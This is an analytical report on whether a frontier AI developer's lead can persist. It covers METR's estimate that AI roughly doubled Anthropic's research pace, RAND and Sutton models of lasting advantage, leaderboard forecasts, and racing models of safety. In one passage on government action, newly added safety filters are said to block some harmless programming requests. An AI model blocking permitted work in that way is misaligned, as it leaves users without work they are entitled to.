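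OpenAI could keep GPT-8 to itself and sell something weaker. Anthropic did something similar in the spring of 2026, when outsiders could use its Mythos model only for cybersecurity while its own engineers used it for research. But a company that holds back its best model gives up sales that help pay for its chips. Competitors do use the models that leading companies sell. According to Second Thoughts, engineers at Google DeepMind preferred Claude to Google's own coding tools, and several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch.

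Whitfill's argument is strongest if leaders release their best models quickly. Quick and delayed releases would produce different patterns in the data. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, so a six-month lag equals about seven points. If AI doubled the pace of progress, the same lag would equal about 14 points.

- If each company speeds up only when its own models become good enough, the follower stays six months behind, and the gap in points doubles to 14.
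- If both companies get equally good tools on the same day, the gap stays at seven points, and the lag shrinks to three months.

A leader that sold its best research tools to everyone could lose half of its lead, measured in time, even if no competitor learned any of its secrets.

### RAND's model of a lasting advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, examines when an early lead in very advanced AI would become permanent. The answer depends on the gaps between a leader and a follower in how good their AI technology is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. The model measures each gap as the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap can widen without limit even if the follower stays the same number of months behind.

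The gaps can reinforce each other. Wide use gives the leader experience that improves its technology, and better technology encourages wider use. Imitation and saturated markets work in the opposite direction. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's temporary initial advantages have faded, the model reduces to two equations:

change in technology gap = λ₁ × technology gap + β × use gap

change in use gap = ρ × technology gap + λ₂ × use gap

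The two λ terms describe what each gap does on its own, and a negative value means that it tends to close. β measures how much the technology improves through use, and ρ how much better technology increases use. The companies or countries converge if

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ.

For example, suppose λ₁ is −0.14, which on its own would halve the technology gap in about five years, and λ₂ is −0.2. Their product is 0.028, so the gaps close if β and ρ are both 0.1 (βρ = 0.01) but keep growing if both are 0.2 (βρ = 0.04). The leader can therefore gain a permanent advantage without an intelligence explosion, just by learning from its customers faster than others can imitate it.

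An intelligence explosion makes λ₁ positive, so the technology gap grows faster as it widens. Since λ₂ is always negative in Sytsma's simulations, the second condition must then fail, and the use gap cannot restore the balance.

When hardware is scarce, it limits how far the leader can spread its technology, but the leader can spend its higher income on more hardware. The gaps can grow without limit if

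βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ),

where μ measures how strongly extra income increases investment in hardware, and λ₃ how quickly a hardware gap closes on its own. A shortage that restrains the leader at first can therefore protect it later. Slow investment delays the widening of income gaps, but Sytsma finds that it cannot stabilise a runaway loop between technology and use. The follower has much more chance of preventing a permanent gap if it acts early, although little works once an intelligence explosion is under way.

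Spillovers have a large influence on these results. To set the highest value of λ₁, Sytsma took a scenario in which AI makes software progress four times as fast. The calculation then assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives imitation:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5,

where 1.4 is the current yearly growth rate of software efficiency in logarithms. If competitors copied everything immediately, the result would be zero. If they copied nothing, it would be 2.1. Sytsma chose the quarter without any direct evidence for it, so the model cannot settle how much of a lead would survive.

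The model also compares countries or blocs, not companies. A country mostly pays for hardware out of its own income, whereas a company can raise money from investors or rent chips from a competitor. Researchers can also move more easily between two firms in San Francisco than between rival powers. Both differences should make gaps between companies close faster than gaps between countries. But a company that falls behind can lose its investors much faster than a country can lose its capital.

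Something like the investment loop already operates among AI developers. Second Thoughts argues that early success brought OpenAI and Anthropic money, customers and talented staff, which brought more success. This loop began before AI had much effect on the speed of research, so the companies' continued success is not in itself evidence of AI self-improvement.

### How much faster is research now?

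The most striking figures measure code output. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, up from a few per cent in February 2025. Engineers were adding eight times as much code as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But AI often writes longer code than people do, and easier coding encourages engineers to build things that were not worth building before, so research output could have grown by much less than eightfold.

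People's own estimates are lower. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, typically reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

METR also produced the best evidence on the overall pace of progress. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, it examined unreleased data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress on that index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as in the previous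 year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it considers this guess very uncertain. It is more confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If a point on the index represents the same proportional gain at every level, this acceleration matches what the two-company model predicts when φ is above 1. But one year of data with such a wide range of estimates is not enough to establish that φ is above 1.

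Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's public and private accounts also differed in emphasis. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2, and METR calculated from one of the report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's mid-July models may already have crossed its early-warning threshold for this risk.

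Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the speed of each researcher. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes that capability depends on both better methods and training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, so labour must speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from their internal models, which is close to Cotra's estimate but, like other self-reports, may be inflated.

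OpenAI describes a similar change, with its agents doing about three days of work for every day a human researcher works (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It does not expect overall progress to rise as fast as its output of code and experiments.

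Udinmwen reports that by November, agents were completing 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed three quarters of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such data with forecasts based on benchmarks. The forecasts implied that models could reliably complete tasks 33 times as long as those they handled inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those they handled inside Google. This gap weakens the case that AI will soon take over all research. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding, because agents can speed up a project considerably by doing many short tasks while people do the rest.

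### Have the gaps widened?

First place has kept passing between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic since late 2025, which suggests that self-improvement has not yet locked in a leader. Among the companies behind them, Moonshot had narrowed its lag by July 2026, while xAI's had grown. Slower self-improvement could explain why some companies have fallen behind, but so could a shortage of money, customers or staff.

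METR's estimate of the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic may have accelerated more than the field as a whole, but Bot Mutiny describes two other explanations that METR gives. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Without knowing which explanation is right, nobody can use the difference as evidence that Anthropic's lead is compounding.

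Public rankings may also miss the gap that matters most. The steady trend on Epoch AI's index covers only released models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Companies use their internal models for research, so a lead could grow for months before customers noticed. METR examined only Anthropic, and outsiders would need similar access to OpenAI and Google to find out whether those companies are keeping pace. Anthropic evidently thinks shared knowledge could still help rivals keep up, since it said its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

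## How likely is a change of leaders in the next few years?

Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level at the end of November 2026, so either could take the lead with a single good release. The lead has changed so often that another change within a year is very likely if any margin counts, and roughly as likely as not if only clear margins count. It is harder to forecast which companies will make up the leading group, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led together for less than two years. Most published forecasts still favour those three over new companies and Chinese developers.

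### How long is a long lead?

Economists disagree about whether 20 years is a long time for a company to lead its market. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate*, argued that they could not settle the question without a benchmark, and nobody had worked out how long a leader would last if nothing in particular protected or threatened it.

The "Chandlerian" view, named after the business historian Alfred Chandler, holds that leaders are ahead because they are more capable, and that capability changes slowly. If a rival narrows the gap for a year or two, the gap tends to widen again. In the "Schumpeterian" view, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, leadership is short-lived because rivals keep leapfrogging each other. A leader may even profit from pausing its investment in research, although rivals can then overtake it more easily.

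Sutton's benchmark lies between the two. In this benchmark, the gap follows a random walk, so each year's change is independent of earlier ones. A gap that has just narrowed is as likely to widen next year as to narrow further.

Even this neutral process produces surprisingly long leads. Suppose two people toss a fair coin thousands of times and each scores a point when their side comes up. There is about a 41% chance that one player will be ahead for at least 90% of the game. Once a player is well ahead by luck, the other needs an equally long run of luck to catch up. A long lead is therefore weak evidence of superior ability. Chance could explain much of OpenAI's last three completed leads on Epoch AI's index, each of which lasted about six months or more.

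### What happened in 45 Japanese industries

Sutton compared this benchmark with the yearly market shares of leading firms in 45 Japanese industries, including beer, margarine, cash registers and colour film. The records ran for at least 23 years between 1974 and 1999. Japan suited the study because mergers, which would have confused the results, were rare there, and only one involved leading firms in these industries.

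In most industries, Sutton found almost no correlation (0.01) between the largest firm's gains and losses in a given year and those of the second-largest. The exceptions were four industries that two firms almost entirely controlled, where one firm's gain was usually the other's loss.

Sutton also found a simple rule for how much shares move. If m is a firm's market share, the variance of its yearly change (a measure of spread) rises in proportion to m:

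variance of yearly change = c × m.

A firm with 40% of the market has four times the variance of a firm with 10%, but only twice the standard deviation. In a typical year it gains or loses about twice as many percentage points, but half as large a fraction of its sales. Sutton explains this by noting that larger firms sell more products, whose separate successes and failures partly cancel out. Because variance is proportional to share, the square root of a firm's share moves by similar amounts whether the firm is large or small. Sutton could therefore model the gap between the square roots of two firms' shares as an ordinary random walk.

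He then looked at passage times, or how long one firm took to overtake another. His first test used the 18 industries in which the top two firms had drawn level early enough, and split the remaining years in half. Under a random walk, the two firms have a 50% chance of drawing level again in the second half, however volatile the industry. This should have happened in about nine industries but happened in only five. Chance alone would produce a result that low about 5% of the time.

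The second test simulated how many leaders the second-largest firm should have overtaken. The table starts from the fifth year of the data.

| Years later | Leaders overtaken | Random-walk prediction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.2–6.0 |
| 5 | 9 | 8.2 | 3.7–11.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 | 7.1–16.4 |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 | 9.4–18.9 |

Nine of the eleven changes came in the first five years, and only two came in the next ten, when the model predicted between six and seven. Leaders that survived the early years were apparently less likely to be overtaken than a random walk implies. The numbers in this table all fall within the range chance would allow, but when Sutton repeated the exercise from four starting dates, the results for two of them fell outside it.

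Leadership therefore lasted somewhat longer than the benchmark predicts. In the published version of the paper, Sutton (2007) limited this conclusion to "at least some industries" and doubted that any one mechanism was responsible. Makers of both cash registers and margarine introduced new products very quickly, but leadership changed repeatedly in cash registers and hardly at all in margarine, where competitors immediately copied each success. Beer companies spent the late 1970s competing over bottles and cans, with little effect on their market shares, but in the 1980s rivals were slow to respond to a new beer, Asahi Dry, and Asahi rose from fourth place to second.

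AI developers copy each other about as eagerly as the margarine makers did, but their technology changes more like that of cash registers. The study therefore gives no simple reason to expect either stability or upheaval in AI. It is discouraging for newcomers, though, because no firm that entered one of the 45 industries during the period overtook its leader.

### The chance of being overtaken

For a random walk with no drift, the chance of an overtaking depends on the size of the gap and how much it moves. Let d be the gap today and σ the standard deviation of its yearly change. The chance that the follower overtakes within T years is

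P = 2[1 − Φ(d/(σ√T))],

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below x. The factor of 2 comes from symmetry. After the follower draws level, either firm is equally likely to be ahead at the end of the period. So for every path that ends with the follower in front, there is another on which it drew level and then fell back.

The table gives results for σ = 5 points.

| Lead | Within 1 year | 4 years | 10 years | 25 years | Median time |
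|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 32% | 62% | 75% | 84% | 2.2 years |
| 10 points | 5% | 32% | 53% | 69% | 8.8 years |

Doubling the lead makes it last four times as long, because the spread of a random walk grows with the square root of time. Some leads last much longer than the median. A firm that starts ten points ahead has a 31% chance of going 25 years without being overtaken.

Epoch AI's index gives a rough value of σ for AI. A typical new leader beat the previous one by about two points, and the median company lead after GPT-4 lasted 78 days. The formula matches those figures if σ is about 6.4 points a year. With that value, a seven-point lead, worth six months of progress, would last a median of about 2.6 years, so past leads in AI may have been short mainly because they were small.

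This estimate is not very reliable, because errors in the scores make the gap look more volatile than it is and because AI progress is not a true random walk.

- Scores change only when a company releases a model or somebody tests one again. The chance of a change next month depends heavily on who is about to release something.
- The pace of progress has not been constant. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the top score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. If σ doubled from 5 to 10 while the lead stayed at ten points, the median time would fall from 8.8 years to 2.2.
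- The gap may have a drift. Copying tends to close it, as Raman and colleagues found, while a larger supply of chips or better automated researchers could widen it.
- A leader usually has more than one serious rival. If two rivals each had a 32% chance of overtaking, the chance that at least one succeeded could be as high as 53%. It would be lower in practice because the same stumble by the leader would help both.
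- Very few companies lead in AI, so it may resemble the four industries that Sutton found too concentrated for his simple model. Nobody overtook the leader in any of those, though the leaders also started a long way ahead.

### Counting past changes

A cruder method avoids most of these assumptions by counting how often the lead has moved from one company to another. If changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one within T years is

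P = 1 − e^(−λT).

The result depends mostly on what counts as a change.

| Measure | Changes of company | Period | Chance within 1 year | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, any margin | 10 | March 2023 – November 2026 | 93% | Over 99% |
| Epoch AI's index, clear margins only | 2 | March 2023 – August 2026 | 45% | 83% |
| LM Arena, leader at each month's end | 2 | August 2025 – October 2026 | 82% | 99% |

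The Arena row uses monthly betting market results collected in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model*. Google won every month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won the next eight, and Google won again in October. OpenAI never won, though it held first place on Epoch AI's index for most of that time.

Two changes of leader are too few to estimate the rate precisely. But to be confident of keeping first place for three years, a company would need much better protection than any has had so far.

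### Did forecasters see 2026 coming?

At the start of 2026 the three leaders were almost tied. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a…* reported scores of 50 for OpenAI, 49 for Anthropic and 48 for Google. In January, *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, tried to predict which developer would have the best AI at the end of the year. It ranked five developers from 1 (best) to 5 on each of five factors.

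| Developer | Models | Data | Compute | Talent | R&D automation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google had the best average, but FutureSearch picked Anthropic because it gave more weight to talent and R&D automation. Anthropic comes first if each of those two factors counts more than 1.75 times as much as the others. FutureSearch reasoned that AI coding tools would speed up Anthropic's research enough to make up for its lack of data and chips.

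In early December, FutureSearch's pick of Anthropic looks good. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first of 74 models, with a score of 65, in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Anthropic has also overtaken OpenAI in revenue. But Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their professional tasks, even though they thought it poor at software engineering, and Google had the top three models on Arena's text leaderboard on 24 November. FutureSearch said only that it was forecasting the quality of companies' AI systems "broadly construed", so no single ranking can settle whether its forecast was right.

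It also gave no probabilities. Someone choosing at random among the three leaders would have been right a third of the time, so one good pick is modest evidence of skill. The reasoning behind the pick suggests more than luck, since METR later found that research at Anthropic had sped up considerably. A warning that xAI's data centres might let it eclipse Google in training large models looks weaker now, because xAI's owner rents much of that capacity to Anthropic and Google.

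### What do betting markets add?

Prediction markets give probabilities. A contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 67 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 67%. In June, Anthropic contracts were at that price in Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* Google was at 15%, OpenAI at 11% and xAI at 2.5%. The market will settle according to Arena's text leaderboard at noon, New York time, on 31 December.

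These odds deserve little trust because traders had staked only $11,618 on the year-end question, compared with $22.3 million on the June market. Google's lead on Arena in November makes the June favourite less likely to win, but a favourite with a 67% chance should lose about a third of the time anyway.

Markets and experts can also disagree widely. In August 2026, *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧*, a Chinese-language news report from 商傳媒, compared their forecasts of which company would top LiveBench's coding leaderboard at the end of the year. Traders on Kalshi, another prediction market, gave Anthropic a nearly 60% chance. An eight-member expert panel gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 36.7%, mainly because it expected OpenAI to release a new coding model.

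The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to companies that Kalshi had not listed. There was some basis for this, since Abacus.AI was fifth on the leaderboard with a modified version of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. A small company could take first place on one test by improving another company's model, even if it could not train a frontier model of its own.

### Could a Chinese developer take first place?

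The 2025 State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese developer would top a major leaderboard within about a year. For the prediction to count, the developer had to lead on broad capability, and State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* adds that the lead should survive routine updates. That page placed the best Chinese models in Arena's top five and described the remaining gap as roughly one release cycle.

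The prediction had not come true on the main leaderboards by its October 2026 deadline. No Chinese company ranked first on Arena at the end of any month up to then, and the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's new index was 12 points behind the leader. In June, Polymarket's traders gave each Chinese developer a chance of about 1% or less of leading at the end of the year.

A random walk implies better odds for Chinese developers than traders gave them. Kimi K3 was about five points behind on Epoch AI's index in July. With σ at 6.4, the formula gives a 25% chance of drawing level within six months and about half that chance of being ahead on a particular day. Traders may have been too pessimistic, and they were betting on a different leaderboard. But the difference in odds also suggests that Chinese developers have a lasting disadvantage, which a model without drift leaves out.

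Chips are the most obvious one. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, reported in late November that Nvidia had halted shipments of AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It had already stopped selling them to China, and tighter American rules are meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. If those rules work, the lag of four or five months is more likely to grow than to shrink. A Chinese developer could still join the leading group by coming close enough to take the lead with its next release, which is easier than holding first place.

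### When might a new company reach the frontier?

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecast when each of six new companies would first have a frontier model. A released model counts as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index, and a private one counts if good reporting and independent experts put it in that class. Its forecast ranges run from the date by which FutureSearch sees a 10% chance that the company has such a model to the date by which it sees a 90% chance.

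| Company | Led by | Median date | Range | Expected compute at end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | April 2031 | November 2027 – July 2039 | 0.29 GW |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin | October 2031 | June 2028 – never | 0.12 GW |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati | January 2032 | July 2028 – June 2041 | 0.9 GW |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | October 2036 | August 2029 – never | 0.16 GW |
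| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean | January 2038 | June 2029 – never | 0.21 GW |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | June 2039 | September 2030 – never | 0.028 GW |

Resources explain much of the wait. OpenAI's Stargate project alone is expanding towards ten gigawatts of capacity, more than ten times what FutureSearch expects the best-supplied newcomer to have. Safe Superintelligence has the earliest date because it has raised about $8 billion and has priority access to Nvidia's next generation of chips, although it employs only about 50 people. Thinking Machines and Reflection have released models, but neither came close to the top five. Reflection's first model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's index in October, when fifth place required 54.

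The last three dates depend more on the companies' goals. Silver and LeCun reject today's approach to language models, so they could make great progress that wouldn't show up on a leaderboard of text models. FutureSearch expects Discovery Loop to mostly use other companies' models to automate research.

FutureSearch concludes that investors in these companies are betting that language models will stall, because otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic will build superintelligence first. But its own dates imply a better chance for the companies as a group than this conclusion suggests. Each of the first three has at least a 50% chance of producing a frontier model by January 2032. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 88% or more. A slowdown among the leaders would help all three, so their chances are not independent, but the combined chance must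 still be above 50%. The same reasoning gives a combined chance of roughly 10 to 30% by mid-2028.

The top-five test is also stricter than it looks. In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on Artificial Analysis's index, so Google's best model would have failed the test on that index. A newcomer could be a serious competitor for some time before passing the test.

### Will the same three companies still lead in four years?

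The simplest forecast for the leading group gives each member the same yearly chance q of dropping out. If the three companies' fates are independent, the chance that all of them are still there after T years is

P = (1 − q)^(3T).

If each of the three leaders independently has a 10% chance of being replaced each year, the probability that all three remain after four years is 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28. The table compares this group with a more stable one and a less stable one.

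| Yearly chance of dropping out | All three remain after 4 years | A particular one remains | None remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 69% | 89% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 28% | 66% | 4% |
| 25% | 3% | 32% | 32% |

A group can be quite likely to lose a member even when each member is fairly likely to stay. If each of the three has a 10% chance of dropping out each year, about two should remain after four years.

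We cannot tell from the record which rate is right. The three companies have spent a combined total of about eight years at the front, counting from when each first led Epoch AI's index, and none has clearly dropped out. The chance of seeing no exits in that time would be about 42% if the yearly rate of dropping out were 10%, and still about 9% if it were 25%. The count is also biased, because it includes only companies that lasted. Meta and xAI each came within a point of first place and fell well behind within about a year. Adding them gives two exits in roughly ten company-years, or about 20% a year.

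A rate below 20% seems reasonable for today's three leaders, because they have more money or better models than Meta and xAI had when they fell behind. The industry is too young to justify confidence in a rate as low as 3%.

The weaker assumption is that the companies' risks are independent. Suppose that half of the 10% yearly risk comes from events that would remove all three companies at once, such as a new method that made their skills and data centres obsolete. The chance that all three remain after four years then rises from 28% to 43%, and the chance that none remains rises from 4% to 19%, because the companies are more likely to lose their places together. Assuming independence can therefore greatly understate the chance that the whole group is replaced.

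### A funding collapse

Past changes of leader are little evidence of how likely a sudden failure is, because Sutton found no yearly change in market share larger than about three standard deviations, and no leading frontier AI developer has yet gone bankrupt. But the leaders have taken on unusual financial risks, such as Anthropic's commitments to pay for future computing power.

OpenAI looks more exposed in the short run. Pejic argues that it is caught in a "down-round trap", in which it may need to sell shares at a lower valuation than before. Anthropic's flotation valued it at $1.5 trillion, when some had expected $2 trillion, and OpenAI has much larger losses and less revenue. Pejic doubts that OpenAI would float at anywhere near the $1.25 trillion valuation it last sought from private investors. A low price would raise less money for data centres, make the company look as if it is losing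 the race, and give employees who hold shares less reason to stay.

How serious this is depends on how fast revenue grows. If OpenAI's revenue kept growing by about half every quarter, it would rise from $10 billion a quarter to about $51 billion within a year. At 10% a quarter, it would reach less than $15 billion, and contracts signed in expectation of the faster growth could ruin the company.

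A general fall in the price of AI shares would also hurt Anthropic, which needs outside money to expand. Google can pay for its models with revenue from search advertising and other businesses, so it could gain ground without improving its research. A collapse could also help a buyer or a newcomer, since thousands of experienced staff and much rented computing power might become available at the same time.

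### Government action

In June 2026, the American government's export controls made a leading model unavailable to customers for 19 days. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and had to suspend it three days later, as 商傳媒 reported. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first on a test of professional work, while noting that it was "not currently available for use". Epoch AI's index also ranked it first. The model returned on 1 July with new safety filters, which also blocked some harmless programming requests.

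The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk works more slowly, by driving away business. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August.

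Anthropic has so far stayed at the front despite the designation. It topped Artificial Analysis's index two months after the ruling and raised a record sum from investors. Its position would be at greater risk if other customers or suppliers also had to avoid it, because it rents most of its computing power from businesses that also sell to the government.

A longer suspension could do more harm than either episode has done. New models have taken first place about every seven weeks, so a company that could not release anything for six months would probably miss three or four changes of leader. It could keep improving its models privately, but it would have to fund the work without revenue from selling them.

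## Does a secure lead make a developer more careful?

A lead gives a developer time that it can use for safety work. How much time depends on how quickly the next developer would catch up, which is probably a matter of weeks between Anthropic and OpenAI. The leader might also use the time for something else, because a secure lead removes some of the pressure to be careful.

### Time and pressure

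Testing, monitoring and waiting use up time and chips that a competitor could use to pull ahead. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points on AI Safety* that companies can sustain such measures only if they have some market power and a lead over their competitors. An AI company sponsored the post, though Decker describes his views as independent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

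Google's caution about releasing a chatbot while its search business looked safe offers some support for this argument.

The opposing argument is that competition keeps developers careful. Amodei wants AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his description of one way this happens. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This works only on a company that worries about losing staff. A leader with no serious rival could more easily ignore job candidates, customers and critics.

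### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the first argument mathematically. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI under these rules.

1. Each of the n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions cost speed.
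4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The result depends on what the teams know about each other.

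Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

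se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then matters more and cutting corners matters less.

Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the best team leads the second by Δ. To beat a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It has no reason to challenge the leader as long as

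s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can take precautions up to that level without losing. If enmity is 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3 and leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A lead of 1 removes the risk. In this version, a larger lead makes the leader more careful.

In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and the weakest teams take the greatest risks. The table shows the chance of disaster in all three versions when μ is 2.

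| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams add to the danger partly because they shrink the average lead, which is μ/(n + 1). When μ is 2, the average lead falls from 0.67 for two teams to 0.33 for five.

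In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability, including their own, than when they have some of that information. A team has a reason to cut corners if it sees a close rival or knows it is weak. But knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is 42% when everyone's capability is public and 56% when each team knows only its own.

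More teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because the winner is less likely to be weak in a larger field. But frontier developers are closer to the version with public information, since rankings show roughly where everyone's released models stand.

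### What the racing model leaves out

The model's most important assumption is that a leader has no use for its margin except safety. Once the leader is sure of winning, it takes every precaution, because only a disaster could still hurt it. A real company could use the same margin to develop new products, raise profits or extend its lead. The model therefore shows that a lead lets a company take more precautions without losing the race, but not whether a secure company becomes complacent.

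The model also covers only one race. First place in AI has passed between companies at least ten times since GPT-4, so a developer that slows down this year can try again with its next release. It should therefore lose less by being cautious than the table implies. The model would fit better if automated research let the leader keep widening its lead, because the next race might then be the last one that mattered.

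Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every precaution slows a team down and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, so competition could encourage that kind. But a developer in second or third place can cause serious harm too.

### How long could a leader stop?

Catch-up time is how long the next developer would take to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of two rival countries to show that this can be longer or shorter than the lead. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has done.

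Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to learn. Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If a stays constant, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ.

For example, suppose the leader is six units ahead and the follower gains one unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up. It would need only six if all its progress came from its own research. So the more a follower depends on copying, the longer the leader can stop before the follower catches up.

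Gan's full model also gives a catch-up time of 12 months, but this is an assumption. Gan took that figure and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, then worked backwards and found that diffusion would have to supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

Growing computing power shortens the time a follower needs to catch up. In Gan's example, each country's compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because research has diminishing returns. If both countries paused and the follower secretly restarted, it would need 12 months to catch up if it restarted as soon as the pause began, 8.6 months if it restarted after a year and 5.7 months after two years, although the visible gap had not changed.

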